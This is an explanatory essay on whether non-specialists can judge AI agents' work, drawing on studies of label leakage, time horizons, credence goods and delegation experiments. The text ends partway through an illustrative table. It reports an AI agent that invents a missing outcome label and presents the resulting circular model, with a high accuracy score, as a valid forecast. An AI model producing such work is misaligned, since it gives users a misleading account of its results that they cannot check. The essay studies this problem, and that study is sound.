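# Checking AI's work: the expertise it takes and how novices acquire it

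## Delegating to AI and the meaning of expertise

Checking AI's work means trying to find out whether an AI system's output is good enough to use. It has become an ordinary part of office work because people now give AI systems tasks that once went to a colleague or an outside professional. The examples in OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) include a small-business owner who reviews a contract and a salesperson who explores a customer dataset that might once have gone to an analyst. Delegation here means giving a task to an AI system while a person or an organisation remains answerable for the result. If the contract contains a bad clause, the business owner still bears the consequences. The subject mainly combines research on human–computer interaction with older work on how people become experts, and it also touches on labour economics and professional law.

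### Four abilities in one piece of work

Suppose a marketing manager with no training in statistics wants to know which customers are about to cancel their subscriptions. She gives a spreadsheet of customer activity to an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps, writing and running code along the way) and asks for a forecast. A few minutes later, the agent returns a notebook, a document that mixes text, code and charts. It contains the reasons for choosing the method, a ranking of the factors that matter most, and an accuracy score above 90 percent.

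The forecast is worthless. The spreadsheet had columns for logins, purchases and support calls, but none for who had cancelled. The agent made up a column that marked customers with few logins and few purchases as "likely to cancel", then trained a model to predict that column from logins and purchases. The 90 percent measures how well the model recovered the agent's own rule. The calculation uses no data on real cancellations, so the score would be just as high if the customers with few logins were the most loyal. Statisticians call this label leakage, because information about the answer (the "label") has leaked into the inputs.

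The manager is invented, but the same fault appeared in a real study. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company a similar task, which the company had used in hiring data scientists. Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using data that do not record who left. They had 30 minutes and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model than the best of late 2026. When the researchers tested the task by giving the agent only the brief, it produced the circular forecast by default, with an accuracy of about 0.90 or more, even though the brief warned that the label was missing. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 handed in a notebook with the same fault.

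The manager's story involves four abilities. They are easy to confuse because a trained analyst usually has all four.

Specifying a task means stating what is wanted precisely enough for someone else to do it. The manager may be the best person in the company at part of this, because she knows what the forecast is for (deciding who gets a discount, say) and so which mistakes would be expensive. But part of it is technical. Someone has to decide what counts as a cancellation and over what period, and notice that the data don't record cancellations defined that way.

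Doing the task means cleaning the data, choosing a method and writing the code. The agent did all of that, and the code runs.

Judging the result means telling whether it is good enough for its purpose. Here that depends on where the outcome column came from. A person who asks can follow the answer without reading much code, but thinking to ask is hard, because nothing obvious in the notebook raises the question and the high score suggests that all is well. The manager has every reason to be pleased with 90 percent, but an analyst who had built such models would probably find it suspiciously high for something as erratic as customers' behaviour.

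A manager who learns that her forecast is circular may still not know how to fix it. The remedy is roughly to get cancellation dates from the billing system, use only activity from before those dates, and test the model on customers it has not seen. She can ask the agent to fix the circularity, but only if she already knows that is the problem. A request that needs no diagnosis, such as "Please check your work," gives the agent little to go on.

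Ma and colleagues describe the human role as shifting from doing to "steering", which they use to cover framing the problem, deciding what to delegate and verifying what comes back. The term seems too broad, since a manager can frame a problem well and still be unable to verify the answer. They distinguish these skills more finely in their experiment. After the main task, they took the AI away and asked participants to edit a flawed plan, then to criticise a flawed notebook and write the next prompt, so that they could see what each person was able to notice without the agent's help.

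### Specialists, non-specialists and novices

Judging is the ability behind the activity of checking. A checker might read the output, rerun it, try it on a case with a known answer or ask a colleague, but someone can do a lot of checking with very little judgement.

A specialist is someone trained and practised in the field to which the task belongs. A non-specialist is a capable worker acting outside their own field. The marketing manager, for example, is a specialist when planning a campaign but a non-specialist when making a forecast. A novice is someone starting to learn a field who may later become a specialist in it. A junior analyst in the first month of the job might accept the circular forecast just as the manager did, but only the analyst is training for a career that requires spotting such errors. Research papers often blur the distinction between novices and non-specialists.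 The participants Ma and colleagues call "novices" include senior designers and a software engineer with more than ten years in the role. All of them are non-specialists in data science, and none is obviously on the way to becoming a data scientist.

Specialists differ from others partly in their tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that they cannot fully put into words and that people learn mainly through practice and contact with specialists. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, give the example of an experienced nurse who notices a shift in a patient's breathing or colour and adjusts the care, often before the monitors register any change. An analyst can put some of this know-how into a checklist for the manager, such as "Find out where the outcome column came from", but cannot list the tacit part, which is whatever makes the analyst uneasy about a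 fault that nobody has put on the list yet.

Rousse and Scapini argue that expertise is changing into what they call orchestration, which means telling good work from bad, even when one may be unable to do the work oneself, and taking responsibility for the outcome. They distinguish intuition from judgment. Intuition is a feel for familiar situations that comes from long experience, while judgment is a reflective grasp of how a particular case is going and why. They emphasize one part of judgment, discernment, which is the ability to tell good work from passable work. They argue that evaluating AI output takes judgment and discernment because the evaluator did not do the work.

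This is a good description of the job. Rousse and Scapini's case for it is philosophical, with illustrations such as an accountant who learns to build business-intelligence systems with AI, and it leaves open how many people can do the job well. Orchestration could also be seen as mostly the old expertise under a new name, since the person who spots the circular forecast does so because they have built forecasts. Rousse and Scapini come close to granting this when they say that the judgment they mean has historically formed in entry-level work.

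### What agents can do in late 2026

AI agents can now do a large class of tasks. The usual measure of this ability is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agents' success rate to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50 percent success rate. It measures how difficult the tasks are rather than how long agents work on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents typically take a fraction of the human time on the tasks they complete.

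The best agents are becoming hard to measure. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, or two working days. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that progress was fast and getting harder to measure. Their update added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. On METR's original plot, the length of task that the best models could complete had doubled every four months.

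An agent's 50 percent horizon is the task length at which it fails about half the time, and those failures are concentrated in certain tasks. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who cannot judge the output cannot tell which group their task is in, and running the agent again does not help with the tasks it always fails.

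The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR designs them to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program can score, and compares the agents with a new hire or freelancer, who lacks the earlier conversations and tacit knowledge that real jobs draw on. The November update added some tasks that call for judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. The research group Epoch AI got a similar result when it tried six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees, including the two that top its capabilities index.

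The unevenness probably comes in part from how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a program can recognise success, as in code and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Agents have therefore improved fastest on work that a machine can check, and the checking left to people is increasingly the kind that no machine does. For the manager's notebook, an automatic test would confirm that the code runs and that the score is above 90 percent, but it would not show whether the score means anything for her discounts.

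### How much AI use falls outside the user's occupation

Ma and colleagues write that 16.8 percent of workplace ChatGPT use involves people taking on work outside their own occupation. Their source is OpenAI's July 2026 announcement, which is based on *Work at the Frontier*, a study by two OpenAI researchers (Chin and Richmond, 2026).

The researchers drew a random sample of more than 800,000 work-related messages from US users in eight occupational groups, including marketing, finance, law and engineering. An AI model matched each message to one activity in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and the researchers compared that activity with the user's stated occupation. They classed 61.5 percent of messages as generic (writing emails, scheduling meetings), 21.8 percent as belonging to the user's own occupation and 16.8 percent as belonging to another. Excluding generic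 messages, the share belonging to another occupation rises to 43.5 percent. This higher figure is arguably more relevant to checking AI's work, because generic tasks such as scheduling meetings don't need a specialist's review.

Marketers sent 24.3 percent of their messages about other occupations' tasks. Calculating financial data was among the three most common finance-related tasks in every group outside finance, so many real users resemble the invented manager. Among users with a typical volume of messages, crossing was somewhat more common in workspaces of two to five seats (18.9 percent) than in those with more than a hundred (16.3 percent). Chin and Richmond suggest, cautiously, that people in small organisations have fewer specialists to turn to. If they are right, the people who cross over more often also have fewer colleagues who can check the result.

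The 16.8 percent is only a rough measure of risk. People can cross an occupational line without going beyond their competence. A marketer who has run regressions for ten years still counts as crossing if O*NET lists regressions under another job. The figure also misses some crossings, because the researchers dropped messages specific to occupations outside the eight groups, such as healthcare, so a salesperson's medical question isn't counted. The messages come from individual ChatGPT accounts, which the researchers linked to job roles through ChatGPT Business, so calling them "workplace use" slightly overstates the case. Most important, Chin and Richmond did not observe how good the output was, whether anybody used it, whether the user could have managed alone, or whether a specialist reviewed it. The study shows that people very often ask for help with work that belongs to other occupations,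 but not how often they rely on answers they cannot judge.

The number of messages is also a poor measure of how much work people delegate, because one message to an agent can start hours of work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026, 80.6 percent of sampled individual users of Codex, the company's agent, had made at least one request that OpenAI estimated would take a person more than 30 minutes. OpenAI's legal and recruiting departments use Codex as their main AI tool.

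### Today's judges and tomorrow's

This raises two questions. The first is whether the person who delegates today can judge what comes back, alone or with help from colleagues, tests and tools. The second is where competent judges will come from in ten or twenty years. The analysts who would catch the circular forecast mostly learned their trade in junior jobs, where they built forecasts, presumably made mistakes, and had someone senior check the results. Agents can now do much of that junior work.

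How worrying this is depends on whether people can learn to judge work without doing it. If someone who has never built a forecast can learn to judge one from a short course and a set of good automatic tests, the loss of junior forecasting work harms junior analysts' careers but not the supply of checkers. If judgement instead grows out of doing the work, every firm that gives its junior tasks to agents saves money now but fails to replace the people who can judge the results. The answer could easily differ between fields, and even between faults in the same notebook. A novice could find the missing column with a checklist, but no checklist item would reproduce the analyst's sense that something was wrong.

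Rousse and Scapini argue that the AI systems that make orchestration necessary may also erode the entry-level jobs and apprenticeships where people develop the judgment it requires, though they call the early employment data "somewhat cloudy". Their argument is weakest in linking the ability to judge work to experience doing it. Specialists have historically learned to judge by doing the work, but this does not show that there is no other way, because firms needed the junior work anyway and had little reason to look for one.

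Most of the specialists who judge AI output in 2026 learned their fields before agents could do the work. They would go on catching errors for years even if the training of novices had already broken down, so testing how well they catch errors would not reveal the problem.

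## When judging work is easier than doing it

Some work is much easier to judge than to do. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone who knows the rules can check a finished grid in a couple of minutes by confirming that it keeps the printed digits and that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Someone who could never have solved the puzzle can be as sure of the answer as a champion. The circular forecast is close to the opposite case, because the marketing manager could read the whole notebook and still be pleased with it.

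### What a check requires

A few outputs come with a test that anyone can run, such as a solved sudoku or some mathematics and software with machine-checked proofs. Someone who asks for a web page can also fill in its order form and see whether an order arrives, but a page that passes may still leak customers' addresses.

If an AI system has summarised a report or copied figures from invoices, a checker can compare the output with its source. This takes time and the ability to read the source, but not the ability to write the summary. Omissions are harder to find than errors because the checker has to read the whole source to notice what is missing.

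Much professional work can't be checked against a source. Judging whether a legal argument is strong or a diagnosis fits the patient usually takes a specialist. For other work, even specialists have to wait for the outcome. Next year's sales will show how far off a sales forecast was, but a single outcome is weak evidence of how well the forecast was made, because chance also affects its accuracy.

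Real tasks tend to need several of these checks at once. Suppose the owner of a British bicycle shop asks an AI system to translate a supply contract from German, which she can't read. She can usefully check that the prices, dates and clause numbers match, but she can't check the wording. A friend who reads both languages can compare the sentences and find a dropped "not". The friend might still accept "warranty" as the translation of both *Gewährleistung* and *Garantie*, as many dictionaries would. In German law, *Gewährleistung* is the seller's statutory liability for defective goods, while a *Garantie* is an additional promise. It takes someone who knows German sales law to see that the translation may have lost a distinction the shop needs, in the clause that could cost it the most. The owner will learn whether the wording protects her only if the frames crack and the manufacturer refuses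 to pay, and most contracts never reach that point.

### Goods whose quality the buyer never learns

Economists have a similar classification, based on when a buyer finds out how good something is. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can inspect before they pay, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes and wine as the respective examples. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers may not know even afterwards.

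Car repair is the standard example of a credence good, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) define in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* as a good where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. If a garage replaces the engine when a small adjustment would have fixed the car, the car runs either way and the driver can't tell the difference. The garage can do too much (overtreatment), do too little (undertreatment), or do the cheap repair and bill for the expensive one (overcharging). Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Doctors' families may differ from other people in other ways, but the gap is what one would expect if surgeons recommend fewer needless operations to patients who can recognize them as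 needless.

AI outputs can be search, experience or credence goods. A picture for a party invitation is a search good, because the user can look at it. A script that renames a folder of photographs is an experience good. A contract review, a piece of tax advice and the manager's forecast are credence goods, at least for the people who typically ask for them. For an experienced analyst, the same forecast is nearly a search good, because the analyst can open the notebook and find where the outcome column came from. Dulleck and Kerschbamer similarly note that patients with a medical education may have no credence problem. The same output can therefore belong to different classes for different users, largely because their expertise differs.

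The remedies carry over less well. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that the market can keep sellers honest if customers are alike, if it would be costly to have one expert diagnose and another repair, and if either verifiability or liability holds. Verifiability means that the customer can confirm what the seller did, for instance by asking the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. The manager can similarly ask the agent for its code and intermediate files. These would show that the agent ran a test, but a manager who can't read them won't learn whether it was the right test. Liability means that the seller pays if the treatment was insufficient. It works on a garage because the garage knows how to do better and will do so when carelessness costs money. An AI agent earns nothing by building a circular forecast, and there is little reason to think that it was withholding a sound one.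 Liability could still influence the company that sells the agent, or a professional who passes on its work. On the whole, though, the economics of credence goods is more useful for explaining the buyer's ignorance than for deciding what a buyer of AI work should do.

### The argument from managers, editors and patients

One could object that people have always relied on work they could not do themselves, so it is not clear why AI should be a special problem. Hospital directors run surgical departments without being able to operate, editors publish articles on subjects they could not have reported, and patients take drugs whose chemistry they do not understand.

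The reply has some force, but these people mostly judge the worker rather than the work. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* says that someone who hears conflicting experts can assess either the issue itself or the experts' reliability. It treats the first option as extremely unpromising because the experts' training gives them such an edge. The comparison with managers therefore depends on whether the evidence people use to judge human experts is also available for AI systems.

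In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use to choose between two experts who disagree: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He was writing about human experts, and some of these kinds of evidence apply to AI better than others.

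The ways laypeople judge experts' arguments work badly on chatbots. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the layperson is in no position to know whether it is true, and exoteric otherwise. Since experts' premises are mostly esoteric, laypeople can seldom judge an argument directly, but they can watch how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages to, that is some evidence that the first has more expertise. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are weak evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. A chatbot's answers are smooth whether they are right or wrong, and a user who asks for the opposite case will usually get an equally polished one. Laypeople can still check the exoteric parts of a chatbot's argument. For example, someone who can't assess a legal argument can find out whether the court case it cites exists.

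Agreement is worth less than it seems, and Goldman shows why with some probability theory. The weight of one expert's opinion is its likelihood ratio, meaning the probability that the expert would endorse a claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the expert would endorse it if it were false. Suppose a reviewer passes 90 percent of harmless contract clauses and 30 percent of harmful ones. The ratio is 3, so someone who thought that a clause was as likely harmful as not should become 75 percent confident that it is harmless when the reviewer passes it. If a second reviewer has the same rates and works independently, the ratios multiply to 9 and the confidence rises to 90 percent. In general, though, the second factor is

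P(second agrees | first endorses, claim true) ÷ P(second agrees | first endorses, claim false).

If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, both probabilities are 1, the factor is 1, and the confidence stays at 75 percent. A reviewer who agrees 80 percent of the time, whether or not the claim is true, also leaves the confidence unchanged.

Asking the same AI model twice is close to asking an expert's follower for a second opinion, especially on tasks the model always fails. A model from another developer gives a better second opinion, but developers train on much of the same text, so a user shouldn't assume that the two models' errors are independent. Goldman raises a similar concern about human experts, who often share teachers and influences.

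Many benchmark scores and outside evaluations of AI models are available, but it is hard to know what to infer from them. A law degree is informative partly because a person who can pass the exams can usually also do many things the exams don't cover. This inference is weaker for AI models. For example, the top-scoring models on Epoch AI's index fell short on Epoch's own work.

A source's interests are often the easiest thing for a layperson to find out. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. A reader who knows that a drug company sponsored a report can therefore be more sceptical of a favourable conclusion. An AI developer's commercial interest is plain enough, but knowing about it doesn't help the shop owner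 work out which clause of her contract is wrong.

Track records are the most promising. Goldman thinks they may be the layperson's best evidence, because claims that only experts can assess today can become checkable by anyone later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. A person who knows nothing about air conditioning can see that a repair worked. In one respect, AI is easier to assess than people are, because it will review two hundred old contracts in an afternoon as a test, which no lawyer will do. The client can then compare its answers with what a lawyer found at the time. The record becomes outdated when the developer replaces the model, and it covers only work whose quality somebody eventually learned. An informal record is less reliable still, because a manager who had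 received ten circular forecasts and noticed nothing wrong would remember ten successes.

### Judging a field without practising it

Many managers also know more about the work than the argument assumes. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call the ability to do a field's work contributory expertise. They call fluency in its language interactional expertise, which a person can acquire by talking with practitioners, without doing the work. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they argue that this fluency can support technical judgements as good as a practitioner's. They regard it as a principal resource for people who manage technical projects, think peer review would be impossible without it, and use it to explain how someone can coach a sport without having played it.

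Their best example is Collins, who spent years among the physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, which was building detectors four kilometres long. Drawing on the objections of a dissenting LIGO scientist, Collins doubted that the team understood the sources of noise well enough to build on that scale. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype had already reached the required noise level, so the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the full-size detector would need to get enough light. It had not. When asked whether power recycling could introduce noise that the prototype's results didn't show, Barish said "Of course," though he considered such noise an engineering problem rather than a fundamental one.

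Collins could not have built either machine, but he found the gap in the argument. Checking AI output is very close to this, so his example shows that a checker doesn't strictly need to be able to do the work, but may need long immersion in the field instead. Collins later passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in an imitation game, a test in which judges compare written answers from a real practitioner and a pretender, but only after nearly a decade of immersion. The organisers also banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove giveaways of style. When he tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself, he got into another heated dispute with the physicists, and Collins and Evans call the attempt "futile and, perhaps, misguided".

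They also warn that a clear account of a science makes readers feel they understand it when they don't. Collins had tested his own readers on this by stopping the transcript after Barish's reply and inviting them to work out what he should say next. The warning applies directly to AI, because a chatbot will explain any contract or forecast as clearly as users like, but that may leave them no better able to find the missing question.

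So managers are a weaker precedent than they first appear. Those who judge technical work well have often spent years talking with the people who do it, or have done related work themselves. Collins and Evans also suspect that interactional expertise fades or becomes distorted without continued contact with practitioners, though they say this needs testing. An editor who has covered medicine for fifteen years might well have interactional expertise, but the shop owner with one German contract does not.

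### Is directing AI a skill of its own?

Rousse and Scapini would say that this leaves out orchestration, which they regard as a new skill, distinct from skill at the task. Their main case is "Maya", an accountant at a restaurant chain whose employer gave her three months to build a live revenue report in Power BI, a data-visualisation program she had never used. At first she pasted in ChatGPT's code and nothing worked. She made progress when she began asking which steps she needed to take and comparing every result with her Excel reports and the company's accounts. She noticed that ChatGPT sometimes returned figures for the whole fiscal year when she had asked for specific days. When she couldn't work out how to structure her data, a financial controller she met in a WhatsApp group walked her through his own approach.

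Some of this does look like a separate skill. Maya learned to ask for steps, to experiment where mistakes would do little harm and to set up comparisons, and she could use those habits on another project. But she recognised the wrong totals because she had fifteen years' experience of restaurant accounts. She could turn a specialist's job into a comparison with a source because she already had the source and knew how to read it. Her comparison covers the revenue figures, but it wouldn't reveal whether the code exposes the company's database to outsiders, which she is no better able to judge than any other non-specialist.

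The economist David Autor makes the general objection well in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024), where he argues that tools usually amplify expertise and seldom replace it. A pneumatic nail gun, for example, saves a roofer time but is dangerous for a hobbyist. He is optimistic that AI will let more people make decisions now reserved for doctors or lawyers, provided they have foundational training in the work. Rousse and Scapini largely accept the point, since they write that the abilities they describe "rest on domain intuition".

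Their one example without any such training is a song that Scapini's eight-year-old daughter made in an afternoon with ChatGPT and the music generator Suno. They credit her with learning to tell when the lyrics expressed what she wanted. She probably did, but she was the authority on what she wanted, and the song was a search good, which she could judge by listening to it. Neither case shows that someone can direct AI well in a field where they lack both knowledge and a result they can inspect. Showing that would take a comparison of people equally ignorant of a field, some practised at directing AI and some not. A single consulting client can't settle the question, especially when one of the two authors led the engagement.

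### Knowing which cases to hand over

A person whose judgement is good within limits still has to know where those limits are. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues call this metaknowledge in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, and they tested it with a task that needs no training. In 2018 they recruited 449 online workers to label 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten labels each time. Some worked alone. Others could pass any photograph to an image classifier, Google's Inception v3. They knew the classifier's overall accuracy but couldn't see its answers.

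People working alone labelled 71.7 percent of the photographs correctly, and the classifier alone labelled 77.0 percent correctly. People who could delegate to the classifier reached 74.0 percent, a gain too small to distinguish from chance and less than they would have achieved by delegating everything. The researchers also simulated the reverse, in which the classifier kept the photographs it was confident about and passed the rest to a person. Accuracy rose to 87.0 percent, not far below the 89.9 percent that a perfect division of labour would have achieved. People could correctly label some photographs that the classifier got wrong, but they were bad at deciding when to delegate.

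To find out why, Fügener and colleagues ran a second experiment with 453 people, who rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. The researchers told one group to delegate a photograph to the classifier unless they were completely certain. The group followed this rule, and the share of photographs delegated rose from 13 to 34 percent, but accuracy rose only from 74.8 to 76.7 percent, about what the classifier could do alone. Enforcing the rule automatically brought accuracy to 77.5 percent. The participants' sense of certainty had some value. Without the rule, the answers they kept were right 87 percent of the time when they felt most certain and 43 percent when they felt least certain. But on the hard photographs, which fewer than 70 percent of people labelled correctly, average certainty bore almost no relation to difficulty, so people delegated these photographs more or less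 at random.

The researchers conclude that participants were willing to use the classifier but misjudged themselves. That seems mostly right, although when delegation was automatic, people reported more certainty on the easy photographs, perhaps to keep the work for themselves. Feedback didn't help either. In 2021, another group that saw the correct answer and the classifier's answer after every photograph delegated 12.4 percent of them, against 12.0 percent without feedback. Accuracy in both groups was a little over 50 percent, far below the 2018 figures, so some participants may not have been trying very hard.

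An image classifier from the 2010s is very different from an agent that reviews contracts. The classifier gave a confidence score for each photograph, and on average the scores matched its accuracy, predicting about 77 correct answers out of 100 when it got 77. A chatbot user usually has no such number. The participants were also choosing who should do the work rather than checking work already done. But choosing how hard to check draws on the same self-knowledge. The shop owner will pay a lawyer to read her translated contract only if she suspects that it contains something she can't see, and she may not suspect the word "warranty" because she thinks she understands it.

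## What people achieve with AI outside their own field

The bicycle-shop owner and her German contract are invented, but since 2024 researchers have put several hundred real professionals in much the same position. They gave people a task from somebody else's job, let some or all of them use AI, and graded the results, usually against the work of people who do that job for a living. Using AI mostly raised the grades, but it was much less reliable in helping people explain their work or identify what was wrong with it.

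### Consultants doing data science

The experiment closest to the marketing manager's case took place at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in March and April 2024. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues randomly assigned 986 of the firm's management consultants to two groups. One group got ChatGPT (GPT-4) and 15 to 20 minutes of training in using it for technical problems. The other got similar training in using Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Many consultants never started, and the main results cover the 487 who submitted both tasks. For comparison, 44 of BCG's data scientists did the same work without AI.

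Each consultant was assigned two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each. In the coding task, they had to write Python code to clean and combine two data files and find the top five customers by average cost. More than 60 percent of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics. In the statistics task, they looked for faults in an analysis plan of the kind ChatGPT might write, and interpreted a model's results. In the prediction task, they used past international football results to estimate how predictable each match was. BCG's data scientists and researchers at OpenAI had designed all three tasks so that GPT-4 could help but would give a wrong answer if a consultant simply gave it the question.

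Without AI, the consultants scored 63 points below the data scientists on coding, 32 below on statistics and 43 below on prediction, on 100-point scales. With GPT-4, the gaps shrank to 14, 12 and 26 points. The gains were 49 points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 or 18 on prediction, depending on the calculation. Consultants with GPT-4 also finished the coding task about 9 minutes sooner and the prediction task about 14 minutes sooner.

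These are big effects for 15 minutes of training. Wiles and colleagues describe the coding and statistics results as "close to the level of data scientists", but that claim is looser than it sounds. The 95 percent confidence interval for the coding gap runs from about 30 points below the data scientists to 2 points above them. The coding score also counts correct steps, and an analysis with nine of its ten steps right may be useless to a client who needs the names of five customers. The researchers had planned to score the final answer, but switched to steps because only five consultants with GPT-4 got it right and none without it did.

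The benchmark is also low, because the experiment compares consultants using GPT-4 with data scientists using no AI. A firm deciding whom to give the work to would compare people who all have AI. Wiles and colleagues sensibly conclude that the two groups' work is not interchangeable, and suggest adding someone with a deep understanding of data science to oversee such teams.

The statistics task comes closest to checking AI's work, because the consultants had to find what was wrong with a plausible plan. The researchers told them not to paste the questions into ChatGPT, so they had to work out for themselves what to ask. Those who were already comfortable coding scored only 5 points below the data scientists. On the prediction task, which left the choice of method open, the comfortable coders gained about 27 points from GPT-4. People who had never coded gained about 9, which could be due to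 chance, as could the difference between the two gains. It would make sense for prior knowledge to matter more when nobody has laid out the steps.

Afterwards everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, such as how to filter rows in Python or the probability of three heads in three coin tosses. The consultants who had used GPT-4 did no better than the others, even on topics they had just been working on, but neither did those who had struggled through with Stack Overflow. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton, a frame that gives a person strength only while it is worn. That seems right for a single session, but the test is weak evidence about learning over months.

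More relevant to checking, Wiles and colleagues also asked the consultants how likely GPT-4 was to solve each of seven problems. It could not solve four of them, which included choosing the best next move in noughts and crosses and splitting a $10 bill among items of different prices. The group without GPT-4 gave it a 65 to 75 percent chance on these four. The group that had just spent up to three hours using it gave estimates 5 to 10 points higher, although the researchers had expected experience to teach people its limits. Perhaps the consultants had watched GPT-4 do impressive things on tasks where they couldn't see its mistakes, and naturally overestimated what else it could do.

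### An outline and an article

Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested whether the distance between people's own field and a task affects what they achieve with AI, using a task that looks easier than data science. In an experiment designed in 2024, 78 employees of IG, a British online trading company, outlined and then wrote an article about investing of the kind IG publishes on its website. A random selection of them had the company's own generative AI tool. Some of the employees were web analysts, who write these articles as part of their job. Others were marketing specialists, who knew what the articles were for but didn't write them. The rest were software developers, data scientists and other technology specialists. The table gives the average marks out of 5 from Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) and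 the group sizes from Rand's *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (2026).

| Group | People | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 12 | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 26 | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 40 | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

With AI, the web analysts, marketing specialists and technology specialists wrote outlines that were about equally good. The marketing specialists' articles also matched the web analysts', but the technology specialists' articles did not. Their average score was 3.42, almost the same as the 3.38 that technology specialists scored without AI. Vendraminelli and colleagues call this a "GenAI wall", the point beyond which AI does little to close the gap between the people who do a job and outsiders.

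In *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, Candelon and Bojinov (2026) draw on interviews with the participants to attribute the results to the different amounts of judgement the two tasks require. An outline is a list of headings, keywords and main points that follows a template, and most people can tell whether one is reasonable. Writing the article takes many small decisions about tone and emphasis, which depend on knowing what a good article does for the company. The technology specialists edited the tool's drafts as though they were technical documentation. They cut phrases that sounded like marketing, shortened articles below the length that works well in search engines, and removed the lines inviting readers to act. One data scientist instead "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing'".

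For everyone, the outline was close to what economists call a search good, one whose quality can be judged before buying, while the article was a search good only for people who knew marketing. This explanation is persuasive, but two accounts of what the technology specialists did are hard to reconcile. Candelon and Bojinov emphasise edits that made the drafts worse, whereas Harvard Business Review reports that many technology specialists copied and pasted what the tool gave them. Iavor Bojinov, who worked on the study, also told Charter, a media company that covers work, that people outside their field are "just performing at the baseline of the model". If so, their articles were as good as the tool's unedited drafts, but if their edits did damage, the articles were worse. Scoring the unedited drafts would settle the question, which matters in practice because someone who damages a draft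 should leave it alone, while someone who passes it on unchanged needs a reviewer.

The evidence that marketing specialists with AI write as well as the web analysts is weak because the sample of web analysts is small. If half of the 12 web analysts had the tool, their average of 3.96 comes from six people, and one of them scoring a full point lower would have reduced it by 0.17. The study could easily have missed a real difference of a few tenths of a point. The result for the technology specialists is based on more people. The tool raised their outline scores by a full point but barely changed their article scores.

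It is less clear that "knowledge distance" is the reason. The researchers could assign the tool at random but not people's occupations, and developers and marketers may differ in how much they care about web articles as well as in what they know about them. All three groups also came from one company, whose executives marked the work. The tool was probably still worth having for the technology specialists. Rand reports that it saved everyone time, with articles taking 22 minutes on average to write with it and 87 without.

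### A high score on invented data

Ma and colleagues graded what people made and also asked them to explain it. The 20 participants, five each of data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers, all worked with the same Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent. Most of those who trained a model to predict resignations made the same kind of circular forecast as the marketing manager. A toy example shows step by step how such a forecast gets its high score.

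Suppose the agent invents a rule to replace the missing record of who left. An employee counts as a leaver if they work more than 8 hours a week outside office hours and spend more than 20 hours a week in meetings. The agent applies this rule to everyone in the data, sets some employees aside for a test, and trains a model on the rest, with out-of-hours work and meeting hours as the predictors. Training is a search for the pattern that best separates "leavers" from "stayers", and that pattern is the rule the agent invented. Finally, the agent runs the model on the employees it set aside. Here are six of them, with a last column that the company's data do not contain.

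| Employee | Out-of-hours work | Meetings | Label from the rule | Model's prediction | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 24 | leaves | leaves | stayed |
| Ben | 10 | 22 | leaves | leaves | left |
| Cara | 3 | 9 | stays | stays | left |
| Dev | 2 | 21 | stays | stays | stayed |
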